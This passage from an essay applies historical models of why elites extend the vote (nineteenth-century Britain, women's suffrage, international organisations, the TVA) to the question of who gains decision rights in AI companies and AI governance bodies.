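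Google is a clearer example of the commitment problem. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that promise. The employees had won a policy but no formal way to stop Google from changing it once the protest was over.

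TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* describes a more recent letter, also about military work, in which nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Like the Maven protesters, the letter writers were asking for a policy, and even if they got it, they would have to be ready to protest again whenever a new contract came up.

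A smaller group of employees may have achieved something more durable. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report risks. California's SB 53, passed the following year, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large frontier developers to set up an anonymous reporting process. The law had other supporters, so the letter wasn't the only reason it passed, but the employees had asked for a specific right that a legislature could write into law. That right is well short of a vote and covers only staff whose work deals with serious safety incidents, but a company can't withdraw it when public attention fades.

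### Opinion polls

Most Americans favour more regulation of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of adults were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, so they don't measure the public's reaction to those incidents.

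Unlike the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, these people can already vote, but they elect legislators, not the directors of AI companies. Their opinions will influence a developer only if enough voters care more about AI than about other issues, and legislators believe that they do. Neither survey question measures this, since a respondent can want strict rules for AI and still vote based on the cost of living.

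Public opinion has therefore won policies at most, and it is hard to say which ones. It makes laws such as SB 53 easier to pass, because legislators who support them take little risk with voters. It may also explain why companies that oppose particular bills usually say they support regulation in general. But no AI institution has created a public seat because of a poll. In the model, broad support for regulation is a constant but mild pressure, and politicians can often satisfy it with much less than a decision right.

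### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A regulator can apply more forceful pressure because it can compel a company to answer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony from companies and sue them for unfair or deceptive practices. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

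So far the inquiry has not won anyone a seat. For now, it gives the FTC information, which the agency normally keeps confidential. People who complain to the FTC don't become parties to the case and can't compel the agency to act. If the FTC and a company agree on a settlement, the agency normally publishes the proposed terms for 30 days of public comment. This gives outsiders a right to comment, but only after the two sides have negotiated the terms.

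The FTC has nevertheless changed who sits on a technology company's board. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. After an FTC investigation, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and Mark Zuckerberg could not remove them on his own, even though he controlled most of the shareholder votes. The settlement also required an outside assessor. Facebook's users did not elect the committee's members, so it gave them protection more than a voice. But the order was legally binding, so Facebook could not drop the committee as Google dropped its promise about weapons.

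An AI settlement could include similar terms, such as a safety committee whose members the chief executive can't dismiss. That depends on what the investigators find and on what the FTC's leaders want. To gain a seat through this inquiry, outsiders would need the support of the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force and has warned against safety rules that protect large companies from competition.

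### Will automation weaken outsiders' leverage?

Everything so far assumes that outsiders can make trouble for insiders who exclude them. Historically, much of their leverage came from their work, because factory owners needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could end this dependence. It compares a future automated economy to that of a state that lives off oil revenue and so has little reason to invest in its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people's participation, and may stop serving them when machines can replace that participation.

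In the worked example, suppose automation cuts the value of disruption from 5 to 1.5 because a strike no longer stops production. Even with a 0.1 chance that the threat returns, a promise worth 1.9 is enough, so the insiders no longer need to offer a seat. If the value of disruption falls below 1, a single payment is enough, and at zero they don't need to offer anything.

Automation could also make repression easier. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, insiders who face a serious threat can repress it instead of widening the vote. They prefer reform only if they would lose more by repressing than they would under democracy in all later periods. Surveillance that needs few human officers would reduce what they lose by repressing. For a company, the nearest equivalent is replacing dissenting staff with AI agents.

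One reply to this argument is that automation may increase the leverage of the people it hasn't yet replaced. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on a new model, the few researchers who do the rest can hold up the whole project. This is plausible in the near term, and it makes staff pressure more valuable during that time. But it doesn't give the general public any leverage, and the researchers lose theirs if AI takes over the last tenth as well.

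Besides labour, people can withhold other things AI companies need, including customers, electricity and land for data centres. Local residents often have a right to speak at planning hearings, and their opposition has delayed or stopped data centres in several parts of the United States. However, a local planning board can decide where a developer builds but not how it tests its models. A company can also move somewhere with less opposition, so this leverage works better when many communities use it together.

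The most important reply is that people in democracies already have rights, and don't have to win them again with each new threat. Norway, for example, had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has kept them. Acemoglu and Robinson go further, assuming in their model that nobody can take the vote back once the elite have granted it. Their own history of France shows that this is a simplification. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and a coup followed a year later. A seat that insiders can cancel once outsiders have lost their leverage is no more secure than a promise.

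The disagreement is therefore largely about whether courts, elections and rival companies would still protect outsiders' rights when their labour no longer did. Nobody can settle this from the history of voting rights, because no elite in that history could do without workers. But if outsiders expect their leverage to shrink, they have a strong reason to use it now to obtain rights that somebody else will enforce. In the example, if the threat will never return, a promise is worth only 1, however sincerely the insiders make it.

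## When insiders gain from widening the vote

Even outsiders who pose no threat may get a vote if enough insiders would be better off sharing power than keeping it. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, built a model of this to explain why Britain widened its electorate in the nineteenth century with so little violence.

Lizzeri and Persico explain why some existing voters gained from widening the vote, although simpler models of politics predict that they would all object to sharing the same tax revenue with more people. They argue that a small electorate served most of its own members badly. Politicians won elections by giving jobs, contracts and bribes to the voters who might change sides, and they spent too little on things that everyone needed, such as drains. With many more voters, these favours became too expensive, and policies that helped everyone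 became the cheaper way to win. Insiders who had never received a favour therefore gained, even though each of their votes counted for less.

### Buying 40 votes or 400

Suppose 100 insiders have the vote and two parties compete for it. Each party has 30 loyal supporters who vote for it whatever it promises. The other 40 insiders are swing voters, who support whichever party offers them more. The winner has a budget of 100. It can either split this equally among the swing voters as favours or buy a public good worth 1.2 to every person, with or without a vote. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Lizzeri and Persico.)

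Favours are worth 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 to each swing voter, about twice as much as the public good, so a party that offers favours beats one that doesn't. The 60 loyal voters get nothing. The public good would bring the insiders 120 in total instead of 100, but no party can win by offering it.

The table gives the result for larger electorates, assuming that 40% of the new voters are swing voters too.

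| Voters | Swing voters | Favour for each swing voter | Winning offer | Each of the 60 loyal insiders gets | Each of the 40 swing insiders gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40 | 2.50 | Favours | 0 | 2.50 |
| 200 | 80 | 1.25 | Favours | 0 | 1.25 |
| 210 | 84 | 1.19 | Public good | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.25 | Public good | 1.20 | 1.20 |

With 1,000 voters, the public good wins because it is worth 1.2 and a favour is worth only 0.25. The 60 neglected insiders go from nothing to 1.2. The 40 swing voters fall from 2.5 to 1.2, so they oppose the change, but they lose a ballot of the insiders by 60 to 40.

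Extending the vote slightly can leave the insiders worse off than not extending it at all. If they admit only 100 outsiders, promising favours still wins, the original swing voters get half as much as before, and the other insiders still get nothing. They have to admit about 110 before any of them gains.

The argument also works only for some public goods. A good worth more than 2.5 to each person would beat favours in the original electorate, so the parties would supply it without extending the vote. A good worth less than 0.25 would lose to favours even with 1,000 voters. Between those values, a majority of the insiders gains from the larger electorate, although the insiders as a whole may lose. If the good were worth 0.5, for example, the 60 would gain 30 in total and the 40 would lose 80.

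The figure of 2.5 assumes that parties must treat all swing voters alike. A party that could pick out 21 of the 40 would still win and could pay them nearly 4.8 each, so the public good would have to be worth more than that to beat it. In the simplest example in Lizzeri and Persico, parties can choose whom to pay. Half the population has the vote, everyone starts with one unit of money, and the public good uses up all the money and is worth *G* to each person. If *G* is 3, a party can take everyone's money and pay slightly more than 3 each to just under a third of the population. They are almost two-thirds of the electorate when only half the population can vote, but a losing minority when everyone can. Widening the vote changes the outcome whenever *G* is between 2 and 4. No insider loses much, because those who were paid were getting only slightly more than *G*.

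### Why neither party offers the public good sooner

If 60 of the 100 insiders want the public good, a party might be expected to win by offering it to them. In the worked example it can't, because those 60 never change sides. The full model has a more realistic version of this, in which voters are attached to a party to varying degrees. A voter prefers party L to party R if

*U*(*c*<sub>L</sub> + *g*<sub>L</sub>) > *U*(*c*<sub>R</sub> + *g*<sub>R</sub>) + *x*

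Here *c* is the favour the voter would get from each party, *g* is the value of the public good each would supply, and *U* converts the total into satisfaction. The last term, *x*, is how much the voter prefers party R for other reasons, such as its religion or foreign policy. If *x* is close to zero, a small favour can decide the vote.

A party that promised more of the public good would win some of the neglected voters, but many would stay with the other party because of *x*. To pay for the promise, it would have to cut favours to the voters most likely to desert it, so it would lose more votes than it gained. Both parties therefore keep offering favours that most insiders would be better off without.

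What the insiders think of a wider vote then depends on how valuable the public good is:

- If its value is low, the parties give every insider some favours. All insiders oppose a wider vote, because new voters would take a share.
- If it is high enough that more than half the insiders get no favours, this majority prefers any extension to none, and a large extension to a small one.
- If it is extremely high, the parties already spend the whole budget on it, and the insiders don't care who else can vote.

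Majority support among insiders may not be enough to widen the vote. A majority can win a referendum on that question alone, but Britain held none. To get reform, its voters had to choose a party that supported it and accept everything else the party stood for. Lizzeri and Persico find that reform still wins if the public good is valuable enough and voters are patient, because decades of better policy outweigh their attachment to the other party. But politicians have only a weak incentive to propose reform, since the insiders who would gain are the ones whose votes are hardest to win.

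The model also assumes that outsiders respond less readily to favours than insiders do. Lizzeri and Persico show that this assumption can be relaxed, and in the worked example outsiders are just as easy to sway as insiders. If insiders can choose which outsiders to admit, they will choose the ones who are hardest to sway with favours.

### Cholera and sewers

British cities in the early nineteenth century badly needed public goods. Bradford grew by 78% between 1820 and 1830, and Manchester by 47%. Many cities had unpaved streets, unfiltered drinking water and no proper sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831–32 and another 62,000 in 1848–49. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. The rich couldn't avoid the danger by living in a better district. The statistician William Farr wrote in 1838 that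 epidemics from London's East End travelled to the west of the city and killed people there.

City governments did little about this. Before 1835 many were self-electing councils that treated the city's property as their own, and some gave their own members long, cheap leases on land. A member of Cambridge's council openly defended using its property for private profit. In national politics, too, seats in Parliament were for sale and government jobs were a reward for votes.

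In a speech in 1822, Lord John Russell, a leading reformer, linked wasteful public spending to small electorates. He counted how members of Parliament had voted on spending he considered wasteful. Only one of the 20 votes from boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants was against it, compared with 66 of the 113 from boroughs with more than 5,000. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose which spending to call wasteful, so his figures are better evidence of what reformers believed than of how much money small boroughs wasted.

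Public spending changed in roughly the way the theory predicts. Local governments accounted for 17% of all government spending in 1790 and 41% in 1890, and Lizzeri and Persico report that much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and roads. Part of the rise in the local share reflects a fall in payments on the national debt, from 39% of the total to 15%, but excluding those payments, the local share still rose from about 28% to 48%.

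Poor relief, meanwhile, fell from a peak of 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the theory that elites widened the vote to buy off a revolution, since the poor should then have received more money. The local bodies that ran poor relief even became less democratic, as laws of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each at about the time Parliament was widening the vote for itself and for city councils. The British elite seem to have been more willing to share power over sewers than over payments to the poor.

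Voters also stuck to their parties much more after 1832. Before then, someone who had voted Tory at one election was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next, as one would expect if votes went to the highest bidder. When bribery in a borough got out of hand, Parliament often enlarged the borough so that it had too many voters to bribe.

The timing is the weakest part of the evidence that insiders widened the vote to get sewers. The first big extension came in 1832, but several cities tried and failed to build better infrastructure in the 1840s and 1850s, and succeeded only in the 1870s. Lizzeri and Persico don't claim their theory is the whole explanation, and think fear of revolution mattered as well.

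### Did poorer voters want to pay for sewers?

Comparing towns is a better test of the theory than looking at national trends, because towns widened their electorates at different times and by different amounts. In national trends, the effect of a wider vote can't be separated from everything else that changed in the nineteenth century. The results from towns are less favourable to the theory.

Chapman (2018), in *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure*, studied an 1894 reform. Before it, property owners in some English and Welsh towns could have up to 12 votes each, and voting was not secret. Other towns already had a secret ballot and one vote per household. The reform imposed this more democratic system everywhere, so Chapman could compare spending in the two groups between 1883 and 1902. The newly democratic towns spent less on public goods than they would have under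 the old rules.

The reduction was greatest where the middle class had been in control, and there was little sign of any effect where the upper class had been dominant. Chapman estimated which class was in control from the number of servants, counting households with one servant as middle class and those with more as upper class.

A later study, Chapman's *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, follows 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. Extending the vote to up to about half of adult men, which mostly brought in the middle class, was associated with higher spending on public goods. Further extensions, which brought in the poor, were associated with reductions of up to about a quarter of the typical town's spending per head.

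Chapman's explanation is that everyone who could vote also paid for the sewers. A poor family might sensibly prefer to spend the money on food. The richest voters also wanted low taxes, because they paid the most, so the poor and the rich together could outvote the middle class. Lizzeri and Persico assume that new voters are harder to win over with money than existing ones. That assumption is wrong if poor voters care more than anyone else about a small tax cut.

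An earlier study, *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2008), found nearly the opposite pattern in data on about 75 towns in 1868, 1871 and 1886. Spending fell as the vote widened to about 40% of men, because lower-middle-class taxpayers resisted paying for sanitation, and rose as it widened further. Chapman repeated the analysis and attributes the difference in results to his larger and more complete dataset. His estimates are probably more reliable for that reason, but neither study supports the idea that every extension of the vote leads to more public goods.

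These studies don't rule out Lizzeri and Persico's account of the 1830s. An act of 1835 had already required reformed councils to spend any surplus for the benefit of their inhabitants, so by the time the data begin, voters were choosing more between sewers and lower taxes than between sewers and favours for a few. The studies also measure what happened after the vote was extended, and the people who voted to extend it could have wrongly expected more sewers. But the studies show that outsiders may vote against a public good if they have to help pay for it.

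### Sharing rights without sharing votes

Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, has a related model in which insiders need outsiders to work. Insiders can seize whatever outsiders produce. Outsiders know this, so they don't bother to produce anything beyond the raw materials they already have. This is the same commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson's elite face, so a promise from the insiders wouldn't help. The model has three stages:

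1. The insiders decide how many outsiders to give secure property rights. These people become insiders and share in anything the group seizes later.
2. Everyone decides how much to invest in producing goods.
3. The insiders either seize the remaining outsiders' goods and divide them among themselves, or use them to make a public good.

If there are *E* insiders, each gets 1/*E* of every unit they seize. A unit spent on the public good is worth *G* to each person, so insiders prefer the public good once *E* is at least 1/*G*. Admitting more people makes seizing less attractive to insiders, and outsiders can then invest safely.

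Suppose there are 100 people, 10 of them insiders, and *G* is 0.05, so that 20 insiders are needed. Each outsider has one unit of raw materials. If the insiders admit nobody, they seize 90 units and get 9 each. If they admit ten people and each of the other 80 produces two more units, the public good is worth 80 × 3 × 0.05 = 12 to each insider, so they do better by sharing. If each of the 80 produces only one more unit, the public good is worth 8 to each insider, and they do better by stealing.

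Insiders in this model never admit everyone. They stop at 1/*G* because each extra member leaves fewer outsiders whose goods they can use. They are also less likely to share when outsiders have a lot of raw materials, because there is plenty to take even if nobody invests.

Langtry suggests China's reforms after 1978 as an example. The Communist Party gave farmers and rural businesses more secure economic rights, and built roads and other infrastructure, without giving anyone a vote. Langtry considers the model a useful match for the reforms, but one country chosen for its fit is a weak test. Insiders at other institutions who want outsiders' work may also be able to get it by offering them some protection while keeping every vote.

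### Does the theory apply to AI institutions?

Lizzeri and Persico's model requires candidates who compete for votes, and AI safety bodies seldom have them. The European Commission appoints the EU's scientific panel, British ministers control the AI Security Institute, and President Trump chose the members of the Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Nobody gets these positions by promising favours to swing voters, so a larger electorate wouldn't make such promises more expensive. A few bodies hold elections, such as the EU's advisory forum, which elects its co-chairs, but the co-chairs have no budget to give away.

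AI institutions can still give out other favours, such as an exemption from a rule or a test that suits a particular company's models. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fit the theory better than most. Suppose its director needed the support of two of the three founding companies and kept it by designing tests that suited them. The third company would then have a reason to admit more members, because the director could not design a test to suit a majority of a large group. This is only a guess, as the founders had not settled the membership rules by late September 2026. FINRA's predecessor is a discouraging precedent, since it opened its board to outsiders under SEC pressure, not because brokers who had lost out under the old board voted for the change.

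Insiders can also keep many of the benefits of AI safety to themselves. Chapman points out that rich Victorians had no private substitute for a sewer system, whereas AI companies often have private substitutes for public safety measures. A developer can fix a weakness in its own model, and members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other about vulnerabilities without telling anyone else. A government can test models for threats to its own security and keep the results secret. Insiders who can protect themselves this way don't need a larger electorate to get what they want.

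A pandemic started with the help of AI would kill insiders as well as outsiders, as cholera did. But in the worked example, the parties supply a public good worth more than 2.5 without widening the vote, and insiders may value safety from such a disaster highly enough to pay for it in the same way. The UK's institute is consistent with this, because it concentrates on security risks and gives the public no vote. Ministers may have had other reasons for that choice, though.

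Insiders who pay for a public good will still usually buy less of it than outsiders would like. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, the best level of spending for a group of *n* people is the level *I* at which

*n* × *g*′(*I*) = 1

where *g*′(*I*) is what one more unit of spending is worth to each person. A group of 100 should stop when another unit is worth only 0.01 to each of them. A group of 1,000 should continue until it is worth only 0.001. If 100 insiders decide for 1,000 people, they stop too early for the other 900. In the same way, a company may test a model enough to protect its own business and stop well before the public would want it to. That is a good reason for outsiders to want a vote, but it gives insiders no reason to grant one.

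Chapman's findings also suggest that outsiders who would have to pay for safety may want less of it. Small developers on a standards body might vote for lighter tests because they couldn't afford the full ones, even if they agreed that the tests were useful. Large companies with weak safety practices would welcome their support, as rich ratepayers welcomed the support of the poor. This isn't a reason to deny small developers a vote, but a body that wants thorough tests should consider how they will be paid for before it gives out votes.

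### Producers and beneficiaries

These theories involve two types of outsider, and AI institutions treat them very differently. Producers help make a shared good. They include an evaluator that tests models, a company that reports its incidents and a government with its own testing laboratory. Beneficiaries gain from the good but aren't needed to make it, like a patient whose hospital escapes a cyber-attack because somebody fixed a model's safeguards in time. Many organisations are both. The hospital, for example, benefits from better safeguards and, if attacked, can supply a report that nobody else has.

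The new voters in Lizzeri and Persico's model are pure beneficiaries, who contribute no skill, money or information. They help the insiders only because there are too many of them to bribe, so admitting just one would be useless. A producer can be worth admitting alone, because insiders want the producer's expertise. But insiders may not have to offer a vote to get it. As in Langtry's model, it can be enough to guarantee that outsiders will be safe if they do the work. For example, companies can promise not to sue researchers who look for weaknesses in their AI models. If researchers publish their results regardless, companies can use them without offering anything in return.

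Most outsiders who gain a significant role in AI institutions are producers, meaning they can contribute to the work. The EU's scientific panel consists of experts who can assess models. The International Network's members are mostly governments that run their own safety institutes. Third-party evaluators get access to unreleased models because developers want them tested. Those who only benefit from the work usually have less influence. Consumer groups and other charities could comment on the EU's code of practice and can sit on its advisory forum, but they have no vote on what the AI Office does.

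Beneficiaries have votes in the UN General Assembly, which appoints the UN's scientific panel, because most of its 193 members have no frontier developer. They also have some indirect influence over OpenAI through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. Neither arrangement came from AI insiders deciding to share power to get better policies. The UN's voting rules and the states' supervision of charities are much older than the AI industry.

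A producer's place also depends on insiders still needing its work. If developers could automate most of an evaluator's tests, they would have less reason to keep giving it access. Beneficiaries don't have this problem, because insiders didn't admit them for their work. But they need an insider who would gain from their votes, and few AI institutions have one.

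## Seats given to gain allies, expertise or legitimacy

Insiders who disagree with one another have another reason to admit outsiders, who may take their side. Insiders may also want outsiders' knowledge, or public acceptance of decisions they mean to keep making themselves. The motive affects how much power outsiders get. Allies need a vote to be useful, but experts can help without one, and insiders who only want a decision to look fair may just invite outsiders to comment.

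### Allies for a divided elite

Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, built a model of an elite divided between landowners and industrialists. They disagree about policies that promote industry, such as building railways, cutting tariffs or funding schools. Everyone pays for these policies through an income tax, but they raise productivity only in industry, so each group wants a different amount:

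- Landowners want none. They pay the tax, and their wage bills rise because factories attract workers away from the land.
- Industrialists want some, because their profits rise.
- Factory workers want more than the typical industrialist does, because their wages rise.
- Farm workers want less than factory workers, and perhaps none. Their wages rise only because factories compete for labour.

Landowners and industrialists each have a party. Both parties offer what the median voter wants, the voter in the middle when all are ranked by how much industrial promotion they prefer. The policy that follows the election is therefore the same whichever party wins. The result still matters because the governing party can raise or lower the income a worker needs to vote in the next election. Factory workers earn more than farm workers, so they qualify first.

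Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 30 landowners and 40 industrialists can vote, while 60 factory workers and 120 farm workers can't. Suppose also that every factory worker wants more promotion than any industrialist does, and that farm workers want none.

| Who can vote | Voters | Median voter | Amount of industrial promotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landowners and industrialists | 70 | An industrialist who wants less than most others | A little |
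| Landowners, industrialists and 30 factory workers | 100 | The typical industrialist | What the industrialists' party wants |
| Landowners, industrialists and all 60 factory workers | 130 | An industrialist who wants more than most others | More than the industrialists' party wants |
| Everyone | 250 | A landowner or farm worker | None |

The industrialists' party, which Llavador and Oxoby identify with nineteenth-century liberals, should give the vote to only 30 factory workers, enough to offset the 30 landowners. The landowners' party, the conservatives, gains nothing from a small extension, because the first workers to qualify side with the industrialists. If it can't win with the elite alone, it should give everyone the vote and rely on the farm workers.

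Several countries fit the prediction that conservatives would favour the larger extensions of the vote. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative prime minister of Prussia, gave all men the vote in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the unified empire in 1871, because he expected loyal peasants to outvote the liberals. Chile's conservatives extended the vote to poorer rural people in 1874 for a similar reason. In Denmark, a Liberal prime minister, J.C. Christensen, blocked further changes once he suspected his party wouldn't benefit.

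This evidence is only suggestive. Llavador and Oxoby rely on their own interpretation of the history of eleven countries and don't test it statistically. They also concede that the working class helped to win the final extensions of the vote, and that their model can't account for some northern European countries that combined fast growth with a large extension.

The model also assumes that parties know how new voters will behave, but Bismarck did not know this. Socialists began to benefit from his reform, and in 1878 he responded with laws against them. An insider who admits allies risks their changing their minds or coming to prefer another party.

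### Why parties wanted women's votes

Women's suffrage is a closer parallel to seeking allies than the extension of the vote to poorer men, who on Przeworski's evidence won it mostly through threats. According to *Conquered or Granted?*, once poorer men had the vote, rival parties organised them and then competed for women's support. Pressure from poorer men thus helped create the competition that gave parties a reason to admit women.

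Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, studies the countries where women gained the vote after some men already had it, about 44% of those that have granted women's suffrage. Politicians there supported reform when they faced serious competition and thought women would vote for them. This helps explain why a legislature might reject women's suffrage one year and accept it the next, when a vulnerable party had an election coming, as Quebec's Liberals did in 1939.

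A party's ideology poorly predicted whether it would support giving women the vote. In 32 countries for which Teele has data, the heads of state in office when women won the vote were split almost evenly between left, centre and right. Chile's conservatives, for example, expected Catholic women to support them. Parties that were less confident of women's support insisted on admitting only the women they trusted. Norway began in 1907 with women who owned property, and the United Kingdom began in 1918 with older and wealthier women.

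Women still had to campaign. Politicians learned from the suffrage movement how women were likely to vote, and could use its organisation to get them to the polls. Nobody has good data on the size of the movement in different countries, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign and party competition each contributed to women winning the vote.

According to the theory, insiders who control admission to AI institutions will grant real votes, but only to groups whose views they can predict. For example, the founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would admit developers that share their support for joint tests. A large company that wanted weaker standards would do better to demand a vote for every small developer too. Developers disagree enough about joint standards that this could happen.

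Governments have similar incentives. The United States couldn't stop the UN from appointing its scientific panel, so it has good reason to prefer smaller groups whose members it helps choose. China has no seat in the International Network and is recruiting members for its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Both countries also have other motives, including trade and prestige. A country that joins either side gets a vote on declarations or testing methods, but not on whether to release a model.

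### Outsiders who do useful work

The best data on why insiders admit outsiders to help with their work come from international organisations, which used to be open almost only to governments. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) examines the formal rules of 298 councils, committees, secretariats and other bodies in 50 organisations between 1950 and 2010, and scores how open each body was to charities, companies and other private groups.

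A body often has several arrangements for outsiders. The score for each is

(range + depth) × permanence × codification

and the body's overall score is the average.

- Range runs from 1, when only a few named or specially selected groups qualify, to 4, when anyone interested does.
- Depth runs from 1, for watching a meeting, to 4, for a right to vote or lodge a legal complaint.
- Permanence is 1 for a lasting right and 0.5 for a temporary one.
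- Codification is 1.5 if a treaty guarantees the access, 1 if secondary legislation does, and 0.5 if officials simply decided to allow it.

For example, charities with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council can make statements at its meetings. This arrangement scores (2 + 3) × 1 × 1 = 5. Charities could also join a side programme at the annual meeting of the Asian Development Bank's governors, which scores (2 + 2) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The weights are judgement calls, but it seems right to give less credit for access that officials can easily withdraw.

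International organisations became much more open, especially after 1990. About three-quarters of the increase came from existing bodies that changed their rules, and the rest from new ones. Even so, 86 of the bodies were still completely closed in 2010, including the executive board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Human rights bodies were the most open, and finance and security bodies the least.

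Openness also depended on a body's role. Outsiders had the most access to bodies that monitor whether governments keep their promises, and the least to those that make decisions. Decision-making bodies that did admit outsiders tended to let them do little more than watch.

Tallberg and colleagues attribute most of the variation in openness to three factors. Organisations wanted outsiders' services, democratic member states were more comfortable with outsiders than autocratic ones, and governments feared losing control over sensitive matters. Democracy among the members had the largest positive effect. The need for outsiders' services mattered most where governments were tempted to break an agreement and private groups could catch them doing it. The International Criminal Court, which relies heavily on such groups for information, was the most open organisation in the sample in 2010. After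 1990, bodies that needed help on the ground also became more open. The Asian Development Bank had started to admit charities in the late 1980s, when it turned towards social projects and needed people who knew local conditions.

Tallberg and colleagues found no evidence that organisations admitted outsiders because their work was technically difficult. They suggest this is because an organisation that lacks technical knowledge can set up its own scientific body. The International Whaling Commission, for example, has a scientific committee of experts chosen by member states. Outsiders seem to gain access when they have information that an organisation can't easily produce itself, such as what is happening inside a prison in a country that breaks its promises.

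Part of the result on monitoring may be circular. Tallberg and colleagues judged a body's need for outside monitors partly from its function and subject, so a body set up to monitor human rights was likely to count as needing monitors. The finding on democracy doesn't have this problem. The data end in 2010 and exclude informal access.

AI summits and the International Network of institutes are less formal than most of the organisations in that sample. Squatrito and Sommerer (2025), in *Informal governance and transnational access in world politics*, collected similar data on 94 informal intergovernmental organisations. They found that no single explanation worked for all 94, and that the same factor could have different effects in different groups. Predictions about summits based on the older study are therefore fairly uncertain.

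Governments' AI institutes still fit the older findings well. Their work is technically difficult, and they have mostly gained the skills for it by hiring people. For example, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung joined the UK institute's staff, but their former employers did not get a seat. The British and American institutes also concentrate on national security, the area where international organisations have been most reluctant to admit outsiders.

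The EU's scientific panel gives independent experts more power than this, since they can vote to issue an alert. But an alert is a form of monitoring, and the AI Office still decides how to respond. Outsiders who offer expertise can therefore expect a role, usually in monitoring, with little say in the final decision.

This kind of seat can still be valuable. Tallberg and co-authors (2018) surveyed more than 400 non-governmental groups working with five international organisations, and argue that groups gain influence by exchanging information for access. The groups may well overrate their own influence. But outsiders can act on the argument by collecting information that insiders need and can't get elsewhere.

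### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The classic study of seats given for legitimacy is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Its leaders promised to work with local people and institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. Selznick studied the TVA in the early 1940s and asked who gained power from this promise.

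Philip Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation, the practice of admitting possible opponents to gain their support or blunt their opposition. Formal co-optation is public. An organisation that needs people to accept its authority gives them seats, titles and responsibilities, but keeps control of the decisions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for instance, ran its fertiliser trials with the help of county farmers' associations. The farmers shared the work and some of the responsibility for its success, while officials kept control of the programme.

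Informal co-optation gives real power to a group that could otherwise do the organisation serious harm, and usually happens out of public view. The TVA co-opted the region's agricultural colleges in this way, along with their advisory services and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby for better-off farmers. It let the colleges run most of its farm programme, and these allies defended the TVA in political fights.

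The TVA made large concessions in return for their support. Under their influence, it gave up a policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. It also opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers and conserve soil in the valley. Black farmers and the colleges that served them got little from the programme. The TVA had more success keeping control of its electricity business, which the alliance helped to protect.

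A study of one organisation can't show how common this is, but Selznick's distinction is useful because it separates a seat's visibility from its power. An outsider's public title may carry no control, and a group can change an organisation's policy without having one. The distinction applies whether or not insiders are sincere, since TVA officials could believe in local participation and still keep the decisions to themselves.

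Participants in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had a public role but no vote. Model providers also had separate workshops. These were not secret, and they don't prove that the providers got what they wanted.

Using newspaper reports of protests, Tallberg and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that international organisations open up to quieten protesters. Protests peaked around 2000, about ten years after the organisations had begun to open up quickly. Researchers have often explained the opening of the World Bank, the IMF and the World Trade Organization as a response to protests, and Tallberg and colleagues think they drew general conclusions from a few famous and controversial organisations. Leading AI companies are also famous and controversial, so a desire for legitimacy may explain their behaviour better than it explains that of a less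 prominent body such as the International Coffee Organization.

### AI companies ask the public

In 2023 two leading developers tried asking the public how AI should behave. Anthropic ran its Collective Constitutional AI exercise with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and about 1,000 members of the public. The principles the participants chose overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the participants' principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

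The experiment suggested that a company could let the public choose a model's principles without making the model worse, but Anthropic kept that choice for itself. It adopted only one principle from the experiment for a deployed model, Claude 3, about respecting people with disabilities. In January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution, written by its own staff with feedback from outside experts. The 2023 participants had no right to vote or comment on this text.

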